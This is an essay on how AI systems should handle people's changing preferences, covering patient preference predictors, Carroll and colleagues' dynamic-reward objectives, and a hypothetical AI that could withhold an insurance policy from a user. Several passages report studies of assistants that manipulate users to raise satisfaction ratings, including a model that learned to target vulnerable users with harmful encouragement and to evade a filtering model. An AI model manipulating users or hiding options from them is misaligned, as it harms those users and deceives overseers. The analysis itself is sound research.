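Marchegiani thinks that personalised predictors face a dilemma. If a patient's emails reveal what she would want, her family would do better to read those emails. If they don't, the model relies on patterns among people in general. If a woman orders Chinese food and watches horror films, for instance, it might predict that she would refuse life support, since other people who refuse it happen to have the same habits. Even if the prediction were correct, it wouldn't rest on her own values. It would also be misleading, because her family would assume that a model trained on her writing reflected her views.

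Marchegiani's alternative is a search tool that finds relevant passages in a patient's records and shows them word for word, with the date and context. Fine-tuning can give a joke from twenty years ago the same influence as a serious remark from last month, but a family that sees the dates can tell that the patient changed her mind. The tool still can't show what she wants if the hardship itself has changed her values and she hasn't written anything since. The dilemma also seems overstated, since scattered remarks might together suggest a view that no single passage states, and a model could be better than a tired relative at noticing it.

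Annoni makes the more basic objection that respect for a patient's former autonomy isn't what gives substituted judgment its moral force. If that is right, the case for automatically preferring the earlier self is weaker, because it usually rests on the claim that only that self could decide autonomously. Earp and colleagues reply in a footnote that they accept the standard account, and that people widely agree that a patient's earlier preferences deserve at least some weight. This seems true, but if the patient's current preferences also deserve some weight, almost any decision is compatible with it. Pettigrew's weights raised the same difficulty.

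In their 2026 reply, Earp and colleagues say that a personalised predictor should identify the values and preferences that patients held "when last autonomous". They accept that its predictions are hard to check, even against what patients say once they recover, because the illness or its treatment may have been a transformative experience. So on their view, Rubin's later gladness wouldn't show that a prediction of refusal had been wrong. They also say that, separately from using the predictor, doctors should ask incapacitated patients about their current attitudes, which may be clues to their earlier preferences or deserve consideration in their own right.

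They suggest studying people who are about to lose capacity. Researchers would use older data to predict what each patient wants, ask the patient shortly before the loss of capacity, and ask again if the patient recovers. This could separate errors about the patient's earlier wishes from errors that arise because the patient changed. If the prediction matched the answer given before the loss of capacity but not the one given after recovery, the predictor was probably right about the earlier self, and the patient had changed.

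Two other objections come closer to the problem of changed values. Bishop objects that a predictor simply extrapolates from a patient's past and can't allow for a spiritual insight or the effect of a family's love. Earp and colleagues reply that relatives also rely on fixed memories. Herington and Kluger object that patients themselves are poor at predicting their future preferences. Earp and colleagues reply that any new tool should be compared with existing practice, and that this objection would also count against advance directives. These replies give good reasons to think that a predictor needn't be worse than a relative or an advance directive, but they don't explain why any of them should override a patient who has changed.

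Schwan asks whether a predictor should predict the choice a patient would actually make or the choice that best fits the patient's values. Earp and colleagues prefer the second. If a patient used to refuse drugs given through a drip out of a morbid fear of needles, they wouldn't withhold the drugs for that reason. But this makes their predictor harder to test, since people's survey answers can express fears as well as values. Someone also has to decide which preferences express fears and which express values. The young Dax Cowart dreaded a life without sight. If that dread was like a fear of needles, his deeper values may have favoured treatment, but if it expressed how he wanted to live, they favoured letting him die. A model given everything he had ever written could still produce either answer, depending on how its designers classified the dread.

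### Approving a predictor in advance

People could avoid some of these difficulties by approving a predictor while they are still well. Shalowitz and colleagues suggested that people could state in their advance directives whether they want a surrogate or a predictor to guide their treatment. Ballantyne and Style proposed that a personalised predictor could draft a directive for the person to correct and approve, an idea Earp and colleagues welcome. Milian and Bhattacharyya have proposed something similar, which they call an assisted living will.

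*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey in which 1,169 people imagined that a car accident had left them unable to make decisions. About 79% would want doctors to use a predictor, and 15% would not. The respondents were again healthy people answering about a future illness, but that is less of a problem here because the survey asked what they would authorise, not how they would later feel.

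Besides making a prediction accurate, a person's advance approval can give doctors a further reason to follow it. Funer and Hempeler draw on Buchanan and Brock's argument that an advance directive is an act as well as a piece of evidence. Someone who signs one has made a decision, whereas a correct prediction of what they would have signed only describes them. So a person who reads a drafted directive, changes two answers and signs it has given doctors a reason to follow it that no prediction could provide. The draft may also have influenced her, especially where she had no opinion before she read it.

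Approval to use an AI predictor has to come from the patient. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a personalised model could sometimes indicate how a patient would view the use of AI predictions in decisions about their treatment. A family might find this helpful, but a model's prediction that the patient would have trusted it can't authorise its use, because a model that is wrong about the patient could be wrong about this too.

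If a patient actually approved the use of a predictor, that would settle who or what should speak for her earlier self. She could choose it over her quarrelling sons, and they would have little ground for complaint. She could even ask her doctors to go by what people living with dementia say they want instead of by what she says now. That would favour her later self, but only because her earlier self had decided it should. Suppose instead that she asked them to go by her present views, and the prediction was that she would refuse antibiotics. If she later caught pneumonia in a nursing home where she had been painting contentedly, Dworkin would withhold the drugs and Dresser would give them, just as they would for Margo. Her signature would show that the prediction was faithful to the woman who signed, but Dresser never doubted that about Margo's document.

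## AI assistants that change the preferences of their users

An AI assistant that someone talks to every day can change what that person wants, unlike a program that predicts what an unconscious patient would want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better. She tells it to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order her fast food.

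In a second version, developers train the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. It therefore ignores her original request and reassures her. Alice ends up eating badly, feels truly satisfied, and endorses what the assistant did. At the start, she would have been horrified and called it manipulation. Joan's year in the infantry also gave her the values by which she approved of it, but nobody had designed the army to earn her approval.

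### A model in which the judge can change

AI researchers often describe a task as a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function that scores each step. The reward function normally stays fixed. Carroll and colleagues let it change, in what they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It has five parts:

- *S* is the set of possible states of the world, such as what Alice has in her fridge.
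- Θ is the set of cognitive states the person could be in. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how they evaluate things, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- *A* is the set of actions open to the AI.
- *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*) is the probability that the world moves to *s*′ and the person to θ′ if the AI takes action *a* when they are in *s* and θ.
- *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′; θ) is the score that the person would give that step when in cognitive state θ.

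Because *T* covers θ as well as *s*, the AI's actions can change the person who does the scoring. Any version of the person can also score any step, including steps that another version lived through. The designer therefore has to add an objective, *U*, that gives each whole history a single score. Standard methods can then, in principle, find the best course of action under *U*, but the model does not determine which *U* to choose.

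Suppose that each week the assistant either soothes Alice's worries or leaves them alone. She starts out worried. She is relaxed after a week of soothing and worried after a week without it.

| | Assistant leaves her worries alone | Assistant soothes them |
|---|---|---|
| Score from worried Alice | 5 | −10 |
| Score from relaxed Alice | 0 | 10 |

Over ten weeks, worried Alice would give no soothing a total score of 50 and constant soothing a total of −100. Relaxed Alice would score them 0 and 100. Carroll and colleagues call such a situation normatively ambiguous because no policy is best by the standards of every self the person could become.

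### Eight ways to score the same history

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table applies them to Alice, assuming that she would have stayed worried without the assistant.

| Objective | Whose scores count | What the assistant does | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Alice as she is each week | Soothes her | Invites manipulation |
| Final | Alice as she is at the end | Soothes her | Invites manipulation even more |
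| Initial | Alice as she is at the start | Leaves her alone | Locks in old preferences, and can still invite manipulation |
| Natural shifts | Alice as she would have become without the assistant | Leaves her alone | Can't improve on that course, and can still invite manipulation |
| Constrained real-time | Alice each week, but the assistant may not alter how her preferences develop | Leaves her alone | Forbids too much |
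| Myopic | Alice now, for this week only | Leaves her alone | Ignores later harm, and can still invite manipulation |
| Privileged | One self chosen by the designer | Depends on the choice | Needs someone to choose, and can still invite manipulation |
| ParetoUD | Every self she could become | Leaves her alone | Forbids too much |

The real-time objective favours constant soothing, even though it seems fair because Alice judges each week as she lives through it. Over ten weeks, constant soothing scores −10 + 9 × 10 = 80, while leaving her alone scores only 50. The later weeks more than make up for the −10 in the first. The assistant would leave her alone if it planned for three weeks, but not if it planned for five. Systems that recommend videos or posts have a similar objective when developers train them to maximise clicks over time.

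This objective can favour something that every self rejects. In another of the paper's examples, a person at first scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once influenced, the person scores them at 25 and 20. Both selves would rather be left alone, but leaving the person alone for all ten steps yields a total of only 50. Influencing the person at every step but the last yields 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. Carroll and colleagues count this against the objective. Pettigrew's verdict on the unhappy parent has the same structure, since he recommends against adoption even though every self prefers it. Whether this is a flaw depends on whether the two selves' scores are on the same scale.

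Under the final objective, a single week is enough to make soothing worthwhile, because Alice becomes relaxed and rates that week 10, whereas a worried Alice would rate a week without soothing 5. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers. Carroll and colleagues think this can resemble the final objective, because reading an answer may change how someone rates it.

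The initial objective protects Alice only because she starts out worried. If the assistant had recorded her preferences while she was relaxed, it would keep soothing her even after a doctor gave her good reason to worry. The objective can also lead people to lose the preferences it serves. In an example the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet. An assistant using the initial objective would push him into poetry and keep him there, although he would hate the life once he had it. The natural-shifts objective has the same result, because his ambition would have lasted without the assistant.

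A myopic assistant looks only one step ahead, so it would not run slow campaigns of persuasion. It would still show people clickbait, which they enjoy at the time but which leaves them disillusioned with everything the system recommends later. Proposals to follow a person's extrapolated wishes fall under the privileged objective, which requires the designer to decide which self is the right one.

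Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, allows a policy only if every self would score it at least as highly as doing nothing. If one of the allowed policies is better than another for some self and worse for none, ParetoUD excludes the other. In one of their examples, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an assistant could talk Taylor into either. Each of the selves Taylor could become prefers its own career, but all of Taylor's selves agree that staying undecided is worst. ParetoUD therefore permits both kinds of persuasion and, like the "as judged by themselves" test, gives no basis for choosing between them. When selves disagree about whether the AI should act at all, doing nothing is often the only policy that passes.

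A more sophisticated formula probably wouldn't solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues describe Bob, whom an AI could turn into a conspiracy theorist, and Diana, who is slumped on the couch and whom an AI trainer could nudge to exercise. At first, each scores being left alone at 10 and being influenced at −100. After being influenced, each scores being left alone at −100 and being influenced at 100. Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, but an objective based only on these scores can't recommend both, because the scores are the same in the two cases. A designer could add information about how the cases differ, but would first have to judge which differences matter.

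Carroll and colleagues find that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be much use, even though they assume that the AI knows every self's scores and exactly how its actions would change them. They doubt that anyone can define the best behaviour once preferences change, but they are cautiously optimistic because people often manage to help one another acceptably without such a definition.

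### Forecasts of approval that come true because of the assistant

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval leads to manipulation. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, and trained it further on ratings from simulated users. Some of these users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.

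Williams and colleagues admit that harmful choices would not realistically turn out so pleasantly for everyone. But in another experiment, where users discussed their problems as if with a therapist, only 2% responded well to harmful encouragement, and the model learned to recognise those users and encourage them while giving the others appropriate advice. Using a second language model to filter out bad conversations helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others, and a developer who looked only at user satisfaction would have seen it rise throughout.

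An assistant can also make its own forecasts come true by holding people to its picture of them. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, represent a user's values as *V* and the assistant's model of them as *M*. The assistant gradually learns from the user, and the user gradually drifts towards the assistant's model:

*M*(next) = *M* + λ(*V* − *M*)

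*V*(next) = *V* + α(*M* − *V*)

Here λ is how fast the assistant learns and α is how strongly it influences the user. The full model also includes the effects of friends, experience and chance. Leaving those aside, suppose Alice has moved from old values at 0 to new ones at 1, but the assistant still places her at 0. If λ is 0.1 and α is 0.3, after one step she is at 0.7 and the assistant's estimate is 0.1. Her values and the estimate eventually meet at λ/(λ + α) = 0.25. The estimate is then accurate, but only because she has gone three quarters of the way back to her old values. If λ were 0.3 and α were 0.1, they would meet at 0.75.

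An accurate forecast of Alice's approval is therefore poor evidence that she would have approved without the assistant's help. To test that, researchers would need to compare her with similar people whose assistants hadn't tried to influence them. Tomašev and colleagues also describe a "trust trap". In their model, people rely on an assistant more when its picture of them is accurate, so they may keep relying on it after both they and the assistant have become poorly suited to their circumstances.

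In their simulations, assistants that adapt more readily as people change do better. This would help users whose assistants hold them to their old values, but not Alice in the second version of her story, whose assistant moves her towards new ones. AI can change people's minds. In an experiment Tomašev and colleagues cite, short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. That is roughly the reverse of what happens to Bob, and most people would probably welcome it.

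### Judging a course of events by the preferences held at its end

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think ParetoUD is so cautious that it would often recommend doing nothing. They regard influence on people's preferences as natural and unavoidable, and want AI systems to keep it within limits. Their ideal system estimates a person's well-being over a whole course of events and tries to improve it, subject to five constraints.

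The constraint they call reflective endorsement uses the preferences the person holds at the end. It sets a limit on how strongly the person would then prefer some readily available alternative to what happened. They include it because people may later regret getting what they wanted, or come to approve of something that felt hard at the time.

Used alone, this test has the same weakness as the final objective. Suppose the assistant is planning ten dinners for Alice, who would regret each fast-food dinner by 2 points, and her total regret must not exceed 5. Without changing her preferences, the assistant could order at most two fast-food dinners. But if it ordered all ten and persuaded her over the same days that diet hardly matters, her regret at the end would be zero instead of 20, because she would judge the dinners by her new preferences.

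The other four constraints are meant to prevent this sort of thing:

- Bounded influence limits how far and how fast a person's preferences may depart from the course they would have taken under some baseline, such as minimal intervention.
- Epistemic integrity forbids the system to increase factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences.
- Inner coherence limits conflict between a person's short-term wants, goals, commitments and values.
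- Empowerment under uncertainty requires the system to keep a person's options open when it is unsure what they want.

If the assistant lies to Alice about her health, it violates epistemic integrity. But it might instead talk a great deal about the pleasures of eating without saying anything false. Inner coherence may not rule this out either, because the conflict between her cravings and her concern for her health would disappear if she stopped caring about her health. Empowerment might give her some protection, but only while the assistant is unsure what she wants. Her protection therefore depends mostly on bounded influence.

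How well Kanwal and Tran's proposal works depends on the baseline and the limits, which they leave open. Their formula for total influence adds up the gap between the person's preferences and the baseline at every step. If the assistant permanently lowers Alice's concern for her health by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, that adds 0.2 every week and exceeds a total limit of 5 in the 26th week. A lasting change for the better, such as a new love of cooking vegetables, would exceed the limit just as quickly if it were the same size. Designers could avoid this by choosing a baseline that already includes the changes they approve of. Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as the baseline for an educational system, and they accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for someone with an addiction. But designers would have to decide which changes are good before choosing the baseline, and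 the formula provides no way to do that.

### Changes of mind and noise

People's answers also change when nobody is trying to influence them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life they would gain and whether they had committed violent crimes. Each session contained 60 such choices. Six came up twice in every session, with the details reordered so that people wouldn't recognise them.

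The researchers analysed answers from 404 people who completed at least three of the five sessions, held over up to two weeks. On average, people departed from their own most common answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice, and they were less consistent when the choice involved more trade-offs. These are percentages of answers, so they don't show how many participants changed their minds.

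The changes made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained models on each person's choices and tested them on that person's other choices. Some people were relatively inconsistent, both in their answers to repeated questions and in how they seemed to weigh the patients' features. One type of model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for people who were relatively consistent in both. The difference was 5 points for a single language model trained on everyone's pooled answers. For the inconsistent group, errors also tended to increase with the number of choices made since training.

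Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI should follow legitimate changes in people's preferences, such as those that come from reflection, and ignore noise from tiredness or inattention. The two can be hard to tell apart. Many participants relied on fewer features in later sessions, perhaps because they were tired and took shortcuts, or because they had worked out what mattered to them. Their choices would look the same in either case, so the researchers recommend also collecting people's reasons.

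Knowing people's reasons would help to distinguish reflection from fatigue, but it might not reveal what happened to Alice. Her new preference is stable, so it isn't noise, and she may be able to defend it well. It is suspect because the assistant produced it to increase her satisfaction, which may not show in either her choices or her reasons.

### What better information leaves open

A common response is that an AI should serve people's informed preferences, meaning what they would want if they knew more and had thought harder. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a partial solution. It works when preferences change because people learn something. If Alice wants fast food only because she has misread her test results, the assistant can explain them, and she will probably want what she wanted before.

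But preferences can also drift, adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment, or change because someone chooses a new way of life. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this genuine value change and argue that the new preferences are no more informed or rational than the old ones. Suppose Alice understands her results perfectly and has come to care more about enjoying her meals than about living to ninety. The assistant has nothing left to explain to her, but it still has to decide whether to keep refusing her fast food. Combining the preferences of her earlier and later selves would require deciding how much weight to give each, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it would also overlook the practical unity that makes her one person.

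Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead meet standards suited to their roles, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should agree on these standards. The assistant that soothed Alice would probably fail such a standard, because a good assistant doesn't quietly talk someone out of a plan she has asked for help with. Nobody would have to decide whether Alice's earlier or later preference was right, just as Dutch law could settle whether Mrs Cornel's written request still counted without finding out what she wanted overall. It is less clear what the standard would require when Alice changes her mind unprompted and asks for a burger. A good assistant might remind her once of what she said before and then order it, or might keep her to her original plan for a week. People who agree that the assistant shouldn't manipulate her could still disagree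 about which of these it should do.

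## An AI deciding whether to leave a hardship in place

Alice's assistant changed what she wanted by talking to her. An AI could also change someone by leaving a hardship in place. Mira is twenty-six and training as a nurse when her father dies. She had guaranteed the loans on his boatyard, so she faces three years of seventy-hour weeks repairing boats in an unheated shed to pay them off. She dreads it. Then the AI that handles her paperwork finds an insurance policy her father had forgotten, which would pay off the loans within a week. The AI also predicts that if it never mentions the policy, she will get through the three years and be glad she had to.

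The prediction is correct. If Mira works off the debt, she comes to value stubbornness and the neighbours who turned up on Sundays to help, and she thinks she used to give up too easily. But if the AI tells her about the policy and she claims the money, she sells the yard and qualifies as a nurse. She then comes to value having energy to spare for other people, and is glad she didn't spend her twenties paying for someone else's mistakes.

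### Six correct predictions and no verdict

The invented numbers below show how much each of Mira's three selves values each whole life, on a shared scale from 0 to 100.

| | Facing the hardship | Being spared it |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier self | 40 | 60 |
| After facing it | 80 | 30 |
| After being spared | 20 | 70 |

Each later self approves of what happened to her. To combine the selves as Pettigrew does, let *w* be the earlier self's weight and give the rest to whichever later self exists in that life:

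facing = 40*w* + 80(1 − *w*) = 80 − 40*w*

spared = 60*w* + 70(1 − *w*) = 70 − 10*w*

Facing the hardship scores higher than being spared when 80 − 40*w* is greater than 70 − 10*w*, which means *w* must be below one third. If the earlier self gets a quarter of the weight, facing the hardship scores higher, by 70 to 67.5. If she gets half, being spared scores higher, by 65 to 60.

The AI has predicted all six numbers perfectly, but *w* isn't one of them. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, reaches the same conclusion about transformative choices in general. Even if an AI could predict what each outcome would be worth to someone and how their values would shift, the rational choice would still be open, because how much present and future preferences should count is a normative question. Villiger also doubts that an AI could predict so well. It could generalise from people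 who resemble Mira, but then it would be predicting their values rather than hers. It could also generalise from her own past, but that contains nothing like three years in the yard.

Even the figure of one third depends on letting only the selves who exist in a life judge it. Suppose the AI instead let both later selves judge both lives and split the remaining weight equally between them. Their scores would average 50 for each life, so the earlier self's preference would decide, and being spared would win however little weight she had. The result also depends on the scale. If the 80 were worth 75 on the earlier self's scale, facing the hardship would win only when *w* was below one fifth. If it were worth 70, facing the hardship could never win.

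### When the prediction helps

The next table keeps the earlier self's 40 and 60 but changes what the AI predicts about the later selves. In each pair, the first number is the value of facing the hardship and the second is the value of being spared.

| Prediction | After facing it | After being spared | Facing wins if *w* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glad either way | 80, 30 | 20, 70 | below 1/3 |
| Both later selves favour facing it | 80, 30 | 75, 55 | below 5/9 |
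| Both later selves favour being spared | 35, 75 | 20, 70 | never high or low enough |
| Sorry either way | 55, 75 | 65, 45 | below 1/3 |

Prediction helps most when the later selves agree. If both would favour being spared, the earlier self agrees with them, and the AI can mention the policy without deciding how to weight the selves. If both would favour facing the hardship, even a Mira who escaped it would wish she hadn't, so the hardship can't have produced that preference. Someone who divides the weight evenly between the earlier and later selves would then leave the hardship in place. But the earlier self still wants to be spared, and her preference prevails if it gets more than five ninths of the weight.

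The last row has the same threshold as the first. If Mira would be sorry either way, the AI learns as little from predicting her regret as it did from predicting her approval. Before telling someone "you'll be glad you went through this," an AI should therefore also check whether they would be glad to have been spared.

These thresholds rest on Pettigrew's method, which leaves out what a self thinks of the life she didn't live. In the second row, the threshold rises because the spared Mira values her own life at only 55. If she valued it at 70 and the life with the hardship at 75, she would still regret being spared, but the threshold would fall back to one third. Anyone who thinks her regret should matter has a reason to distrust the average.

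### Asking Mira

The obvious alternative is to tell Mira about the policy and ask what she wants. She would claim the money, since she assigns a value of 60 to being spared and 40 to facing the hardship. Asking her gives all the weight to her earlier self and assumes that the person who is there to answer may decide for the people she might become. It also avoids a complaint like that of Dax Cowart, who valued the life he ended up with but not the decision that forced it on him. If Mira worked off the debt without being told about the policy, she might love her life and still be furious when she found out.

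Asking doesn't work if the person is a small child or unconscious, and it works less well if the answer depends on the wording. Mira might say yes to "Do you want to be free of the debt?" and hesitate at "Do you want to give up your father's yard?" The AI would also have to decide how much of its forecast to share. Villiger discusses digital twins, models trained on someone's personal data that could simulate them after a transformative experience. A twin who had worked off the debt would tell Mira that she'd be glad to have done so. But a twin who had claimed the money would also say she'd be glad of that choice, so she should hear from both. Villiger doubts that talking to a simulation would make someone's future self feel more familiar than talking to a real person who was once much like them would.

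Mira could also have set the weights when she first started using the AI. The AI could then apply her own view of how much her later selves matter, even to hardships she had never imagined. But a small difference in the weights can change the result. If she gave her earlier self 30% of the weight, facing the hardship would win by 68 to 67, and if she gave it 35%, being spared would win by 66.5 to 66. Few people could say whether their own figure was 30% or 35%. Her later selves might also reject whatever number she chose, so setting the weights in advance still lets the earlier self decide.

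The AI's designers might think Mira's weights are irrational, for instance if she gave her later selves almost no weight. Pettigrew discusses a similar disagreement, in which someone cares so little about their retired self that they refuse to save, and a government official thinks this is irrational. Pettigrew would allow a nudge towards saving if the person holds that view only because a supposed expert misled them about the arguments. If they know the arguments and still disagree, he thinks the government should respect their view. An AI that followed this advice could correct Mira's mistakes about the evidence, but it couldn't replace her weights with better ones.

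### Trying the hardship a little at a time

Ullmann-Margalit advised breaking a big decision into small, reversible steps. The AI could tell Mira about the policy and suggest that she try the yard for a while before claiming the money. She would learn something about the work that she couldn't learn from a forecast, and could stop if she hated it.

This assumes that she can go back, and that the trial doesn't change the person who judges it. The money will still be there, but Mira may have changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives love as an example of gradual transformation. Smiling at a new acquaintance or having a first coffee or dinner together doesn't transform anyone, but after several decades someone may have changed in ways they couldn't have imagined.

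The result could then depend on how often the AI asks. At the start, Mira values being spared 20 points more than facing the hardship, and after 36 months she values facing it 50 points more. If her preference shifts at a steady rate, it reverses after 36 × 20/70 months, or a little over ten. If the AI asks every month whether she wants to go on, she stops after the first month, but if it asks once a year, she carries on because she slightly prefers the yard by then. The AI can't use its forecast to find the right interval, because choosing an interval amounts to choosing whether Mira answers before or after her preference reverses.

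Small steps are still useful when the main uncertainty is about facts. If Mira doesn't know whether her back can stand the work, she can find out by doing it for a month. But some hardships, such as bereavement, can't be tried for a month and then reversed.

### Rules that don't depend on what she will approve of

A measure of welfare that ignored her preferences might settle the question. If three winters in the shed would ruin her health, almost any such measure would favour claiming the money. But if the two lives differed mainly in what she came to care about, such a measure would probably help as little as it did with Joan.

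Somebody also has to choose the measure. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper about designing AI to support human flourishing, asks whether individuals, communities, AI companies, democratic institutions or some combination of them have the standing to define flourishing. It also asks when an AI may resist a user's stated wishes for the sake of their longer-term good. It leaves both questions to future research. If a company chose the measure, it could be making the same decision for millions of people in situations like Mira's.

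The AI could instead default to helping when someone asks, which wouldn't require it to know the weights or predict anyone's approval. But Mira can't ask it to claim on a policy she has never heard of, so this default alone would leave her in the yard. The AI should therefore also tell people about ways out of their difficulties that they would plausibly want to know about.

Some people shouldn't get help just because they ask. A child who wants the AI to do her homework may need to do it herself, and Alice asked her assistant in advance to refuse her later requests for fast food. In such cases someone has to decide whose request counts. For an adult like Mira, who understands her situation and has made no earlier request, telling her about the policy and helping if she asks seems best. This leaves the decision to her, but it doesn't show that her life would be better without the hardship.

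### A right to find out who one will become

Some philosophers think people have rights over their own transformation. In *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy*, Akhlaghi (2022) asks when it is permissible to try to stop someone from making a transformative choice. In one example, Charlie considers dissuading his brother Adam from becoming a parent.

Akhlaghi rejects three views of when Charlie may interfere in Adam's decision about having a child. On these views, Charlie may interfere if parenthood would change Adam for the worse, if interfering would be in Adam's best interests, or if having a child wouldn't maximise Adam's expected utility. All three require knowledge that Charlie doesn't have. Even if Charlie is a parent himself, he can't tell from holding his own baby how it would feel for Adam, who might feel fear and resentment where Charlie felt love. And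 if Charlie did know, he would still have to decide whether Adam's present interests or his future ones mattered.

Akhlaghi proposes instead that people have a right to "revelatory autonomy", a right to decide for themselves whether to find out who a transformative choice will make them. The right rests on the value of self-making. People can't control who they will become, but they partly make themselves by choosing to find out. Other people therefore have a duty not to interfere unless they have weightier reasons, as they would for stopping someone who wants to go on a killing spree to see what it would do to him. The duty is stronger when a choice is more likely to change someone's core values, so interfering with a decision to go to university takes more justification than interfering with a decision to try a first cheeseburger.

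Even a reasonable argument can violate this right if someone presses it too early or too hard, or speaks as if they knew what the experience would be like for the other person. In a University of Cambridge article, Akhlaghi adds that giving people facts they lack can be justified when they ask for them.

Akhlaghi limits the right to experiences people choose and leaves the others for later work. Mira didn't choose her debts, so the right doesn't directly settle what the AI should do. But the right protects her decision to find out who she would become, and she can't make that decision if the AI hides the policy. So it doesn't support leaving her in the yard uninformed, even though she would certainly find out there. Once she knows about the policy, the right clearly applies. If she decides to work off the debt anyway, the AI shouldn't claim the money behind her back or keep arguing with her.

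Part of Akhlaghi's case would be weaker if the AI could forecast perfectly. The AI knows what the yard would be like for Mira, so it wouldn't be claiming knowledge it lacked. But it would still have to decide whether her present or future interests mattered. Akhlaghi's answer is that the decision belongs to the person now facing it, and that answer doesn't depend on anyone's ignorance.

In *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?* (*Res Publica*, 2025), Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald argue that there is no such right. They object that Akhlaghi offers little support for the right beyond calling it highly plausible, and gives no separate argument for the duty. They also think the right fits transformative choices badly. On its most plausible reading, it would exclude many transformative choices and include many choices unlikely to transform anyone. Finally, they argue that Akhlaghi's account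 handles our ignorance of the future no better than the three answers it was meant to replace. That seems fair, since Charlie can't tell how strong his duty is without judging in advance how much parenthood is likely to change Adam.

They do accept what they see as Akhlaghi's main insight, that interfering in other people's transformative choices, even by rational persuasion, is justified much less often than we usually think. Mira loses little if they are correct, because an AI that accepted the insight but not the right would still have reason to tell her about the policy and then leave the decision to her.

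### A right to stay as one is

Silver (2026), in *Don't Tell Me to Change*, defends a right that fits Mira's situation more closely. Silver argues that people who have the choice are entitled not to undergo a transformative experience, even one that would make them better off. Samuel, for instance, is seventeen and has enough credits to start university a year early. Starting early might be the smarter decision and make him happier in the end, but Silver thinks his parents would wrong him by forcing him to skip his last year of school.

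Silver also uses the film *The Terminator*, in which Sarah Connor learns that her future son will lead humanity in a war against machines. Silver imagines a man from the future demanding that she have this child. She may well have a duty to do so, given what is at stake, but the demand still seems to wrong her, because she would have to become a different kind of person. Like Akhlaghi, Silver bases the right on self-authorship. People have values of their own, and not just urges, partly because their earlier decisions shaped them. They may therefore stand by the person they have become, although someone whose way of life wrongs others, such as a bully, might forfeit the right.

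For Mira, this seems to favour claiming the money, because working off the debt would reverse her preference, while being spared would only strengthen it. But Silver is mainly concerned with people who compel others to change, and the AI didn't create her debts. Silver uses "compel" loosely enough that someone who steps firmly to one side of a footpath compels the person coming the other way to adjust, but merely leaving an obstacle in place may still not count. The case against the AI is stronger because Mira relies on it to handle her paperwork, so its silence keeps her in the yard. The right also applies when people have the choice, and it would be strange if the AI could get round it by making sure she never learned she had one.

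Silver's right to stay as one is gives less guidance when both paths would change someone, as the army and the two years at home would each change Joan. If both changes were transformative, she couldn't exercise the right, and it would give an AI no reason to prefer either path.

### Hardships people are trying to grow through

People sometimes want a difficulty because of what it may teach them to value. Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, calls this aspiration and distinguishes it from two other ways of changing. In self-cultivation, people change to serve values they already have. When Callard visited her family in Hungary, her hosts put meat in everything, and she gave up vegetarianism because she already cared about being a good guest. People can also change passively, such as when someone abroad gradually loses her accent.

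Callard was aspiring when she began a doctorate in classics. She could see something good in the life of a classicist, but she could only have described what she hoped to gain vaguely, as fulfilment. To learn what was valuable about that life, she translated thousands of pages, wrote Greek prose in the style of Herodotus and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin. She disagrees with Ullmann-Margalit, who thought that anyone judging such a choice must arbitrarily favour either the old self's reasons or the new one's. *Proleptic Reasons* (Callard, 2016) argues that an aspirant has a third kind of reason, because she knows that she doesn't yet fully appreciate something and wants to appreciate it better. *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"* (Thomason, 2019) explains that these reasons appeal both to who someone is now and to who they are trying to become.

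The table can't show whether Mira is aspiring. She might value the two lives at 40 and 60 because she hates boats. She could also give the same numbers but have started learning to plane a hull, because she suspects her father saw something in the work that she has missed. If the AI leaves her in the yard, it lets something happen to her in the first case, but in the second it may be leaving her with something she is trying to do.

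That doesn't mean the AI should hide the policy from the second Mira. Her aspiration gives it no reason to leave her in debt. She could pay off the lenders and keep the yard, and she would probably learn more about boats if she weren't working seventy hours a week to meet the repayments. But her aspiration does give the AI a reason to let her do the planing and make her own mistakes, because she is learning by working things out, which she couldn't do if the AI designed and directed every repair.

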